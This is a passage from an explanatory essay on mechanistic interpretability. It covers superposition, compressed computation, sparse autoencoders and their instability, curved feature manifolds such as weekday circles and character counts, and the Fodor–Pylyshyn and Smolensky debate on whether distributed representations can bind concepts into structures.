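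If each of the three features is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active on only 0.7% of inputs. The triangle's average squared error is about 0.004, compared with 0.05 for a network that stores two features perfectly and ignores the third. If each feature is active half the time, the triangle has the larger error, 0.56 compared with 0.5.

Some of this error comes from how the network reads the features. When only two features are active, a decoding method that used this fact could recover both strengths exactly, because the activation vector lies between their two directions. But when all three are active at equal strength, the activation vector is the same as when none is, so no method can distinguish the two cases from the vector alone.

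The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point with one neuron that stores the difference between two yes-or-no features. A ReLU can recover both features almost perfectly if they are rare, but no linear readout explains more than half of the variation in either. A researcher who tries only weighted combinations of neurons could therefore wrongly conclude that a feature is missing.

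Interventions are also harder to confine to one feature than in the rotated example with a and b. If only the second feature is active and an experimenter turns on the first by adding its direction to the activation vector, the reading of the second falls from 1 to 0.5, even though the experimenter meant to change only the first. The activation vector therefore translates exactly into three separate variables only while at most one feature is active, unless the network has a better way to read the features.

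### Overlap that carries meaning

Patterns of activity can also overlap for a different reason. Olah distinguishes *composition* from superposition using Simon Thorpe's 1989 examples, in which on-or-off neurons represent colored shapes. Suppose there are four colors and four shapes, and only one object appears at a time. A local code needs 16 neurons, one for each combination. A compositional code needs eight, one for each color and one for each shape. A dense code needs only four, because four neurons have 16 patterns of on and off, one for each object.

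In the compositional code, a green square and a green circle share an active neuron because both are green. A later neuron can respond to everything green using that neuron's output alone, and what it learns about green squares can carry over to green circles. In the dense code, two objects may share active neurons only because the code has to reuse them. Their overlap doesn't indicate a shared property, and in general no weighted sum of the four neurons picks out the green objects.

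Both strategies draw on the same limited set of patterns. The 16 patterns of four neurons can represent every combination of four features or 16 objects that never occur together, but not both. A network can mix the two strategies if only some combinations need to be represented. In one of Thorpe's codes, neurons A and B together mean green, and D and E together mean square. The colors are in superposition with one another, and so are the shapes, but any color can combine with any shape.

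This distinction matters for whether distributed representations differ from symbolic variables in complexity or in kind, because people often credit distributed representations with both generalizing to new cases and storing more concepts than there are neurons. The generalization comes from composition, as when the network described by Hinton and colleagues extended a fact about chimpanzees to gorillas. A symbolic model can do something comparable if it has variables for the properties that apes share. The extra storage comes from superposition, a form of compression, and computers routinely compress symbolic data. Neither benefit by itself requires a representation that symbolic variables can't express.

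### Rotating the neurons of an image classifier

In the code where A and B together mean green, no single neuron stands for green. *Network Dissection* (2017), by David Bau and colleagues, used a rotation to investigate whether this is typical of trained networks. Earlier work had found single neurons no easier to interpret than random combinations of them, which would mean that neurons were an arbitrary choice of axes.

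Bau and colleagues rotated the activations of one layer of AlexNet, an image classifier trained to recognize scenes, by varying amounts. For each amount, they counted how many different visual concepts matched individual units. The rest of the network undid the rotation, as in the example with a and b, so its answers stayed the same. But the number of concepts that matched individual units fell as the rotation increased. The follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), used a layer of 256 units and found a significant drop in both networks it tested.

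*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) supports the explanation that the nonlinear function leads some concepts to align with individual neurons during training. A ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so it treats the neurons' axes differently from all other directions. When the layer had no nonlinear function, rotation didn't reduce the number of interpretable units, although there were far fewer of them before rotation.

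Trained networks are therefore partly local. The test doesn't suggest a difference of kind, since a rotation loses no information. It also uses a fixed list of visual concepts, so it would miss any others.

### Compressing a known program

Nobody has a full list of the variables in AlexNet, so we can't check what training did with each one. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Tracr* by starting from programs they had written. Their compiler converts a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer that runs it. A transformer's layers read from and write to a shared activation vector, and Tracr reserves separate, perpendicular directions in that vector for each variable.

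One program takes a string of letters and computes the fraction that are x, up to and including each position. For "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiled transformer has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold inputs such as letters and positions, one records whether the current letter is x, and one holds the fraction.

Lindner and colleagues then trained a matrix that compressed the 14 dimensions into fewer, while keeping all the other weights fixed. Training rewarded the compressed network for matching the original's answers and the output of every layer. The network did the task essentially as well with six dimensions as with 14, but got worse with fewer than six.

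They looked more closely at a version with eight dimensions:

- The input for the letter x, the record of whether the current letter is x, and the fraction mostly kept dimensions of their own.
- The compressed network dropped the inputs for the letters a, b and c, which the program doesn't need.
- The codes for the positions overlapped. This does little harm, because no two of them are active together.
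- The input for x and the record of whether the current letter is x shared part of the space, because they contain nearly the same information.

The second program sorts a list. Its compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but the similarity between its layers' outputs and those of the original compiled network stayed at about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. Lindner and colleagues traced the discrepancy to the variable for where each item should go. The compiled network had a separate dimension for each possible place, whereas the compressed one seemed to store the place as a single number.

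The variable apparently survived, but anyone still using the compiler's map would have misread it. Compression can therefore preserve a program's variables while changing the map needed to find them. The experiment can't show whether ordinary training produces such variables, because these networks started as programs and were trained to stay close to the originals.

### Imitating a larger network

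Ordinary networks may still resemble Tracr's compressed ones. Elhage and colleagues hypothesize that a trained network is "noisily simulating" a much larger, sparser network with the same features and no interference. If they are right, we could translate the trained network by writing out the larger one, with a neuron for every feature. The trained network would then differ from a symbolic model mostly in complexity.

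But the noise affects behavior. An attacker can make small changes to many features, chosen so that their interference adds up instead of canceling. Elhage and colleagues tested a toy network with such changes, limited to a tenth of the average size of the input, and found that its vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. The larger network has no interference to exploit, so we could not predict these failures from it.

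Interference also makes the connections between features hard to interpret. Some weights seem to link two features only because the features' directions overlap. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) consider such weights a central obstacle to moving from explaining a model's behavior on one example to explaining the whole model.

### Computing with overlapping features

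A network has to compute new features as well as store old ones. For example, it might need to compute AND for every pair of m yes-or-no features. The simplest method uses one neuron per pair, which computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and outputs 1 only if both features are on. With a million features, that requires about 500 billion neurons.

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, found a method that needs far fewer neurons as m grows. Each neuron receives a random subset of the features and activates when at least two of them are on. Averaging the outputs of the neurons that receive both features in a pair shows whether both are on. Other active features sometimes activate these neurons, but the average stays close to the right answer if few features are on. The number of neurons grows only about as fast as the square root of m, ignoring logarithmic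 factors, even if the features are themselves in superposition.

Small errors would accumulate over many layers, so Hänni and colleagues insert layers that reduce the interference after each step. With these, a network with d neurons per layer can imitate a sparse logical circuit about d^1.5 wide on all but a negligible fraction of inputs.

Adler and Shavit proved a limit on how far this can go. Suppose that one design must be able to compute any ordered list of k ANDs, with its weights determining which list. Specifying a list takes about k log k bits, and these bits have to be in the weights. A network with n neurons per layer and a fixed number of layers has roughly n² weights, so k can grow no faster than

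n² / log n

For n = 1,000 this bound is about 100,000, ignoring constant factors. Adler and Shavit also constructed networks that come close to it. The bound does not apply to storage alone, because the number of features that n neurons can store grows exponentially with n.

This result is encouraging for translation. Turning a network into a decision tree can produce trillions of leaves, but if each computed feature takes up its own share of the weights, a symbolic version with one variable per feature needs at most about as many variables as the network has weights. Shi and colleagues point out that the bound applies to a design that must handle every list, and that a network with one fixed task can need far fewer weights. For example, a network that computes AND for every pair can have far more outputs than weights, but that task can also be written as a very short program.

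These results are less informative about actual networks. They concern yes-or-no features that are sparse, meaning rarely on, and some apply only to enormous networks. Shi and colleagues calculate that one factor in a bound by Hänni and colleagues is about 25 billion for a million features. Hänni and colleagues don't know whether a significant fraction of the features in real networks are sparse, and admit that their whole way of looking at networks "could turn out to be thoroughly confused". They also prove that one can read off the AND of any pair of features from a wide enough network even if its weights are random. Finding a feature in a network's activations therefore doesn't prove that the network uses it.

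### Networks that learn to compute this way

Training doesn't always find these solutions. In 2025, Braun and colleagues described a network that seemed to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 inputs with only 50 neurons. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found that the design accidentally mixed a little of each input into the correct answers for the others. The network did better than expected by fitting this mixture, and once they removed it, the network did no better than one that computes 50 of the functions and ignores the rest.

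Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the mixture. With the usual squared error, the network again learned only half of the 100 functions. When they instead used the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large mistakes more heavily, the network learned all 100 about equally well.

Each input activates a "codeword" of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to ten to twelve codewords. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this account by moving the activations for one input onto the neurons of another input's codeword. For every pair with codewords of equal length, the strongest output switched to the second input's. They also rebuilt the network from its codewords and three other numbers. The rebuilt network's error was 1.13 times the original's, while ignoring half of the inputs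 gave an error about 28 times as large.

This is close to a translation into symbolic variables that also holds under intervention. The translation is approximate because the trained network's outputs are slightly too small, which limits interference, and because part of the variation in its weights remains unexplained.

Language models show some signs of similar mechanisms. Hänni and colleagues cite an experiment in which small changes to GPT-2's activations barely affected its output, which they call weak evidence that the model corrects errors. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) mentions newer evidence that large language models correct errors in specific features. Such correction would keep interference from building up from layer to layer, so the larger, noise-free network would describe the real one better.

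These results make a good case that superposition is compatible with a difference only of complexity, apart from the errors that interference causes. But they all start with a known list of features. Elhage and colleagues generated theirs at random, and Lindner and colleagues took theirs from a program. For a trained language model, researchers have to estimate the features from the activations, using tools such as sparse autoencoders, and the model may not have a definite list of features to find.

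## Whether learned features can be split into basic units

If a network's activations are a compressed list of symbolic variables, researchers should be able to decompress them and get the same list each time. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a list of features *canonical* if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no feature breaks down into smaller ones). They and others have used this standard to judge sparse autoencoders, the main tool for this decompression.

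### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers first collect many activation vectors from one place in a network. They then train a sparse autoencoder, itself a small network, to take each vector apart and put it back together. Its *encoder* turns an activation vector x into a list f of strengths, which is usually much longer than x:

f = ReLU(W_enc·x + b_enc)

Its *decoder* contains the *dictionary*, which has one direction for each entry in the list. The decoder adds up these directions in proportion to their strengths:

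x′ = W_dec·f + b_dec

Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty:

L = ‖x − x′‖² + λ·Σᵢ fᵢ

The penalty favors rebuilding a vector from few entries, and λ sets how much it counts. Every direction has length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller, without using fewer entries. A popular variant, TopK, has no penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths. For the three features that shared two neurons, with directions 120 degrees apart, a perfect dictionary would contain those three directions and rewrite the vector (−0.5, 0.87) as the strengths 0, 1, 0.

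The entries come without names. To name one, a researcher or a language model looks at the passages that activate it most and describes what they have in common. A separate language model then uses the description to guess which new passages activate the entry. The description scores well if these guesses are right.

Anthropic researchers reported the first prominent successes, on a one-layer transformer in 2023 and on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. The 2023 team conjectured that a large enough dictionary might contain a network's "true features". Some people hoped to use a complete list of these features to check a model's safety, for instance by confirming that the model would never lie.

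### Larger dictionaries

The 2023 team had also noticed *feature splitting*. One dictionary had one entry for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, while a larger dictionary had three, one each for letters, digits and encoded text. If the splitting eventually stopped, the final pieces could still be the basic units.

Leask and colleagues compared eight dictionaries for the same layer of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 entries. They inserted entries from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and checked whether the reconstruction improved. Some entries improved it, so the smaller dictionary had lacked the information they added. For example, the 1,536-entry dictionary had an entry for the phrase "make sure", and the 768-entry dictionary had nothing similar. Other entries made the reconstruction worse because the smaller dictionary already contained the same information,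 which was then counted twice. Some of these resembled several of the smaller dictionary's entries at once, as if they were combinations of them.

To test whether learned features can be split further, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 entries. The second autoencoder had 2,304 entries and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It split an entry for Albert Einstein into science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. A language model given descriptions of an entry's parts picked the correct entry from five options 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. The Einstein entry is clearly not a basic unit, although the decompositions are rough and account for only 55% of the variation in the directions.

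The sparse autoencoder's penalty can produce such combinations by itself, so they don't show that GPT-2 has no atoms. Suppose a network has perpendicular directions for "blue" and "square". A dictionary with an entry for each needs strengths of 1 and 1 to represent a blue square, a total of 2. A single "blue square" entry halfway between them needs a strength of only √2, about 1.41, and rebuilds the vector equally well. With three colors and three shapes, six entries would be enough, but a dictionary with room for nine can lower its penalty by having one for each combination, even though the network's atoms are the individual colors and shapes.

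### Broad features with missing cases

The same pressure distorts the entries for two concepts when one includes the other. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, gives the example of pigs and mammals. Every pig is a mammal, so both dictionary entries should activate for a pig. But fewer entries activate if the "pig" entry includes the mammal direction and the "mammal" entry stays off, an effect called *feature absorption*. The "mammal" entry then stands for mammals other than pigs, and anyone using it to find texts about mammals would miss every pig. In practice the gaps can look arbitrary, as with a hypothetical entry for words starting with S that fails to activate for 5% of them.

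*A is for Absorption* (2024) reproduced the problem in artificial data where one feature was active only if another was. Absorption was the best solution under the penalty. When the features' strengths varied, the broad entry weakened instead of switching off, and TopK autoencoders showed this partial absorption too. To study absorption in real models, researchers often use the first letters of words, since they know the right answers. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) counts a case as full absorption if all the main entries for a letter are inactive and one other entry supplies at least 40% of the signal for that letter.

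Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) speculate in *Parasite Features* that a single entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary could combine a direction that distinguishes inputs with an unrelated direction that changes the output.

### Different random starts

A canonical list should also not depend on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of sparse autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random initial weights. They matched the entries of the two dictionaries one to one and counted a matched pair as shared if its directions overlapped by at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder.

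Dictionaries of about 33,000 entries for the small language model Pythia 160M shared 42% of their entries, and dictionaries of about 131,000 entries for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Among nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the entries in each had no match in any of the other eight. Many unmatched entries were still easy to describe, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Agreement increased with longer training and with a penalty on total strength in place of TopK, but decreased with larger dictionaries.

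Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer a less discouraging interpretation. They trained 96 sparse autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how often each entry reappeared in the other runs. The average was about 75%, but most entries reappeared either almost always or almost never. Removing the stable entries damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, which were active less often. The unstable entries mostly responded to punctuation, capital letters and fragments of words, while more of the stable ones responded to phrases and broader meanings. GPT-5 could use descriptions of the entries to tell the two groups apart with 88% accuracy.

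The unstable directions differed from run to run, but together they covered much the same part of the activation space. Part of the disagreement between runs is therefore only about which axes to use, as with the rotation of a and b. Gerasimov and colleagues also built new dictionaries from the entries that reappeared most often. After brief further training, these dictionaries reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary ones. GPT-2 therefore has a fairly stable core. Paulo and Belrose's figures make it less clear how large that core would be in a bigger model with a bigger dictionary.

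### Unexplained activation and untrained networks

Even the largest dictionaries reconstruct activations imperfectly. In Leask and colleagues' series for GPT-2, increasing the number of entries from 768 to 98,304 cut the average squared error from 2.72 to 1.14, but the last doubling cut it by only 6%. Replacing the layer's activations with the largest dictionary's reconstruction recovered 98% of the predictive performance that GPT-2 loses when those activations are set to zero. The missing 2% may still be serious, because setting the activations to zero ruins the model, and 2% of such a large loss can matter. We can't tell from the error alone whether the remainder is rare features, structure that no sum of directions describes well, or noise.

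However, sparse autoencoders also find plausible features in models that have not been trained. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting activations. In the larger models, descriptions of the entries these autoencoders learned scored about as well as those for the trained versions. The scores fell nearly to chance only in a control test that kept the trained weights but gave the model fresh noise in place of each word.

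A random network still passes on some of the structure of its input, so an entry can respond reliably to one particular word. Most entries in the random networks were this simple. In the trained networks, entries in later layers depended less on individual words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. Even so, a good description of a feature isn't enough to show that the network learned it.

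### Days of the week on a circle

The features discussed so far have each been a single direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) argues that some features need several dimensions and can't be split into independent one-dimensional features. The paper uses sparse autoencoders to find such features in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, including circles that represent the days of the week and the months of the year.

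In an idealized version, the days are evenly spaced around a circle, with Monday at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Wednesday at (−0.22, 0.97). Neither coordinate is a concept by itself, and changing one without the other leads to a point off the circle that stands for no day. But the angle works well as a single variable, and adding a day increases it by about 51 degrees. The same study found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B used their circles to answer questions that require counting forward in days or months, and that the circles reflected a continuous notion of time.

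Later work qualifies both findings. *Arithmetic in the Wild* examined how Llama 3.1 8B works out which month is six months after August. The model does represent the months as a circle, but it finds the answer by addition rather than by rotating the circle. It adds 6 and 8 to get 14, an intermediate variable that a programmer might well have used, and later layers convert 14 into February. When the researchers transferred the intermediate state into an ordinary addition problem, the model usually gave the expected sum (sometimes with an extra 100, as in 114) and never a month. When the state came from a question about months that the model had answered incorrectly, the sum was still right in 63% of transfers, so in those cases the model had failed only at the conversion.

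In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether the points between days on Llama 3.1 8B's weekday circle mean anything. They moved the model's activations around the circle at a constant speed in an early layer. The output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between. Adding a clock time to a sentence moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, about as far as irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" did, whereas neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, but an equally large push in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours.

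The spaces between days on the circle don't seem to represent uncertainty between two days, because sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" mostly moved the activation toward the center of the circle rather than around it toward the other day. The weekday circle therefore behaves much like a symbolic variable with seven possible values. Gupta and colleagues note that weekdays are already discrete, so other curves may be continuous. They also caution that a region where the output hardly changes may not be a state the network normally uses.

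The arrangement still matters for anyone who wants to intervene. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, changed Llama 3.1 8B's activations from one value of a concept to another, either along a fitted curve or in a straight line. Along the curve, the answers passed through the values in between, such as from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Along the straight line, the answers jumped between distant values, and the model sometimes favored unrelated words. For people's ages, distances between activations along the curve had a correlation of 0.999 with distances between the model's outputs, against 0.36 for straight-line distances. These interventions were close to the output. Gupta and colleagues also found a smooth change along the weekday circle when they intervened there, but the change came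 in steps when they intervened early in the model.

### Counting the characters in a line

A count is a better test of continuity, since it can take many values. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, an Anthropic study that first appeared in 2025, examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line in text of fixed width. A symbolic program could do it with two rules:

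remaining = width − count

start a new line if the next word and its space are longer than remaining

Suppose the line width is 50 characters and "element with atomic number 50, also called" has used 42. Eight remain, so "tin" fits, since it needs four including the space. If the atomic number is 13 instead, the next word is "aluminum", which needs nine and has to go on a new line.

Claude 3.5 Haiku represents each of these quantities. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lie along a twisting curve, with 95% of their variation in six dimensions. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions, and a straight line would not separate the counts well enough. The curve is a compromise that keeps the counts distinguishable in few dimensions.

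Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the text, estimate how many characters remain. They do this by rotating the curve for one quantity until it lines up with the curve for the other at a certain distance. Several heads with different distances together give a finer estimate. In an intervention test of the curve, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the part of the activation that represents a count of 42 with the average for another count, and the model changed its decision about the line break.

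A dictionary of ten million features contained ten that tracked the character count. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from 45 to 65, and their strengths together gave the position. This breakdown is accurate, but it replaces one variable with ten, each with its own connections. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra work a "complexity tax". T-Tech's follow-up, *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, reports that features in other models had similar hill-shaped responses, and that automatic descriptions often missed their role in counting.

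### Is a curve a variable?

A variable in a symbolic model can take continuous values. The sprinkler model could have a slot for temperature, and that slot would still be separate from the others. We could translate the curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku by finding the point on it closest to the activation and writing down the count at that point. The count would then be the atom, and the ten features would be overlapping ranges of counts. Gurnee and colleagues treat the size of the activation in this subspace as the model's confidence, so the translation might need a second variable. The translation would also be noisy, because their estimates of the count from the activations were typically off by about five characters, whereas a program's counter is exact.

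Colors are harder to split into basic units. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B arranges them on a curved surface, with hue running around it and lightness along it. We could describe a position on this surface by hue and lightness or by another pair of numbers, and neither pair would be the only correct one, so colors have no unique list of basic units. An ordinary symbolic description can do without such a list. Image-editing programs can describe a color by its hue or by its amounts of red, green and blue, and they convert one description into the other.

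A difference of kind would be more plausible if much of a network had no manageable set of coordinates. The evidence can't rule this out, because researchers have mostly studied dates, temperatures, counts and other concepts with an obvious scale, which are the easiest to translate. Gurnee and colleagues admit that their approach takes a lot of researchers' time and becomes difficult when nobody knows how to parametrize a concept.

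### Other ways to divide a network

Researchers have responded to these problems by changing how sparse autoencoders learn. Gerasimov and colleagues list several attempts from 2025 to make dictionaries more consistent. One tied the entries to typical examples in the data, and another used text that the language model had written itself. A third ordered the entries and required the first part of the list to reconstruct the activations without the rest. Such constraints can make runs agree, but they can also lead every run to the same mistake, so agreement doesn't prove accuracy.

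Hierarchical dictionaries are meant to keep broad concepts from disappearing into narrow ones. In a *Matryoshka* autoencoder, small dictionaries sit inside larger ones, and each has to work by itself. Bhalla and colleagues tested this design and four others on Llama 3.1 8B. On average, the dictionaries needed many more entries to cover a curve than the curve had dimensions. For calendar years, most dictionaries had some entries that responded to the last digit and others that carried information about the decade.

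Bhalla and colleagues think this explains part of the instability between runs, since many different sets of patches can cover the same curve. They propose treating curves and surfaces as the basic units, and they tried to recover them by grouping entries that tended to be active together or to exclude one another. They found groups for temperature, color and political bias, and a previously unidentified one for how uncertain a scientific measurement is. They regard the grouping method as a workaround until someone designs a tool that looks for shapes directly, because entries that respond to several things at once make the groups less distinct.

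One can divide the weights instead of the activations. A weight matrix can be written in many ways as a sum of simple parts, each of which responds to one direction in its input and produces output along another. Braun and colleagues proposed choosing the parts so that the network needs only a few of them for each input. This method counts a pattern only if the network's weights use it, which might exclude many features that merely reflect the input. But their tests used toy networks, and even there the right answer was hard to know, since one of them was the misleading network with 100 inputs and 50 neurons.

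*Arithmetic in the Wild* suggests what such parts might look like in a language model. It traces the addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in one layer, which the model uses for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. The neurons fall into separate clusters, each of which computes the sum on a circle of a different length, such as 2, 5 or 10. The cluster for 10 tracks the last digit. The researchers found the clusters by looking for repeating patterns that earlier studies of arithmetic had described, and an automatic method would have to find the clusters without that help.

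## How patterns of activity combine concepts into structures

"Dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs" contain the same three concepts, so a list of a network's active features could be the same for both sentences. To tell them apart, the network also has to record which animal does the chasing. A symbolic program can do this with one slot for the chaser and another for the chased. It is less obvious how a network could do it, and the strongest argument for a difference of kind starts from this problem.

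### Representations with and without parts

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, illustrate the argument with two machines that infer A from "A and B". The symbolic machine writes expressions on a tape, and whenever one has the form "P and Q", it writes P. The network has a node labeled "A and B" that excites a node labeled "A".

Both machines get the right answer. But on the tape, the expression "A and B" physically contains the expression "A", and one rule works for every expression of the form "P and Q", however long P and Q are. The node for "A and B" has no such parts, although its label does.

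If the node is distributed over a thousand neurons, the separate neurons still don't stand for A or for B. They might stand for finer properties, so that the pattern for "cup" includes "has a handle", but Fodor and Pylyshyn deny that this makes "has a handle" a part of "cup" in the way that "Mary" is a part of "John loves Mary".

One remedy is to give the network separate features for a person in each role, such as "John as agent" (the one who acts) and "Mary as patient" (the one acted on). This fails when the network has to represent two facts at once. "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" and "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" both need the same six features: John as agent, Bill as agent, Mary as patient, Sally as patient, loving and hating. More specific features, such as "John as someone who loves Mary", would distinguish the two sentences, but then the network would need about as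 many features as the language has sentences.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's evidence that minds do use parts is that thought is *systematic*. Anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". Someone who learned English from a phrase book could easily know one and not the other, because each phrase would be a separate item. They bet that animals are systematic too, so an animal that can pick the picture in which a square is larger than a triangle could also learn to do the reverse. We would expect this if both thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements. A network with a node for each thought could have either node without the other. It could also infer P from "P and Q and R" but not from "P and Q".

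Fodor and Pylyshyn grant that a network can have structured representations if someone builds it to simulate a symbolic machine, but they argue that the network is then only the hardware for a symbolic system. An ordinary computer of the time, the VAX, was itself a network of elements that switch when enough excitation reaches them.

A network differs in kind from a symbolic model if its representations have no parts, but Fodor and Pylyshyn conclude that such a network can't be a good model of the mind. If its representations do have parts, the network is a symbolic model with complicated wiring.

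The weak point in Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument is the assumption that a distributed pattern behaves like a node. They say in a note that replacing each node with a pattern over many units changes nothing relevant. That is true if the patterns are arbitrary, but a network could also build the pattern for a sentence out of the patterns for its words.

### Binding with tensor products

In 1988 Smolensky thought it "far from clear" that networks were powerful enough for high-level cognitive tasks. His *tensor products* are a method for building structured patterns. They use one vector for each concept and one for each role:

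dogs = (1, 0), cats = (0, 1)

agent = (1, 1)/√2, patient = (1, −1)/√2

To bind a concept to a role, we multiply every entry of the concept's vector by every entry of the role's vector. The result is a matrix called the *outer product*, written ⊗, with a row for each entry of the concept and a column for each entry of the role. To represent "dogs chase cats", we add two of these matrices:

dogs ⊗ agent + cats ⊗ patient

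Each matrix has four entries, so four neurons can hold it.

| Pattern | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dogs ⊗ agent | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| cats ⊗ patient | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| **"dogs chase cats"** | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| cats ⊗ agent | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| dogs ⊗ patient | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| **"cats chase dogs"** | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

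Swapping the roles moves the minus sign, so the two sentences have different matrices. Just adding the vectors for dogs and cats would give (1, 1) for both sentences.

To find out who is chasing, we multiply the matrix by the agent vector. For "dogs chase cats", this gives

top row: 1/√2 × 1/√2 + 1/√2 × 1/√2 = 1

bottom row: 1/√2 × 1/√2 − 1/√2 × 1/√2 = 0

Multiplying by the agent vector gives (1, 0), which is dogs, and multiplying by the patient vector gives (0, 1), which is cats. For "cats chase dogs", the same two steps give cats as the agent and dogs as the patient. The results are exact because the two role vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. Smolensky had noted that a single symbolic step, such as fetching an item from memory, often becomes many small numerical operations in a network. Here, fetching the agent takes four multiplications of single numbers and two additions.

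Reading out both roles turns the four activations (0.71, 0.71, 0.71, −0.71) into (1, 0, 0, 1), where the first two numbers are a slot for the agent and the last two are a slot for the patient. This is a rotation in four dimensions, the same kind of operation that separated the variables a and b. We can also change one slot without changing the other. Adding (−0.71, −0.71, 0.71, 0.71) to the activations replaces dogs with cats as the agent, giving (0, 0, 1.41, 0), the pattern for "cats chase cats". This code therefore translates exactly into symbolic variables, and the translation still holds when we intervene on the neurons.

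The method can also represent more complicated sentences. The verb can have a role of its own in a larger matrix, and a whole sentence can fill a role in another, as in "Mary knows that dogs chase cats". But each level of nesting multiplies the number of neurons by the length of the role vectors. With 1,000 numbers per concept and 10 per role, a simple sentence takes 10,000 neurons, a sentence inside a sentence takes 100,000, and one more level takes a million.

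### Whether the parts are really there

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected that the parts of a tensor product are never *tokened*, meaning that they are not physically present when the whole is. The word "dogs" is there on the page in "dogs chase cats", but a network representing that sentence contains only activations. They argued that parts that aren't present can't cause anything, and so can't explain what the network does.

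The example above makes this objection look weaker than it is, because dogs and cats each have their own row of neurons. If the animals have distributed patterns too, with dogs = (0.6, 0.8) and cats = (0.8, −0.6), the activations for "dogs chase cats" are (0.99, −0.14, 0.14, 0.99), and none of the numbers for "dogs as agent" appears among them.

Still, multiplying by the agent vector gives (0.6, 0.8), so a later neuron can respond to the agent and ignore the patient. The part therefore has effects, which is enough to meet the standard of intervention. It has them in the same sense that a southwest wind pushes a boat north as well as east, even though there is no separate northward wind.

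But the wind also illustrates a real difficulty, since one can divide it along any pair of directions. Likewise, the original matrix for "dogs chase cats" is equal to

(1, 1)/√2 ⊗ (1, 0) + (1, −1)/√2 ⊗ (0, 1)

which binds two other concepts to two other roles. The activations alone don't determine which parts a structure has. The weights that read them do, so someone who looks for the parts has to study how the rest of the network uses the pattern.

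Tim van Gelder agreed that the parts are absent but drew a different lesson. Ferrone and Zanzotto (2020), in *Symbolic, Distributed, and Distributional Representations for Natural Language Processing*, describe his two ways of combining symbols. In *concatenative* composition, the symbols sit side by side and keep their form, as words do on a page. *Functional* composition requires only a general, reliable process that produces the whole from its parts, and the whole may look nothing like them. Van Gelder saw the difference between distributed and symbolic representation as one of kind. He argued in 1990 that genuinely distributed representation is inherently non-symbolic, so networks that use it can't even implement a classical symbol system.

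His conclusion follows if symbols must keep their form in storage, but that is a demanding condition. The tensor product doesn't meet it but still allows an exact translation of everything the network stores, so we can still understand the network in terms of symbolic variables despite a difference in this sense.

Ferrone and Zanzotto treat distributed codes as approximations of symbols, which makes the difference between the two a matter of degree. They ask how well we can recover the individual symbols from a code, and how well we can recover their arrangement. A code can lose either one. If we represent each word by how many vowels and consonants it has, "eats" and "some" get the same vector. If we give each word its own neuron and add up the vectors for "a cat swallows a mouse", we can recover all the words but not who swallowed whom.

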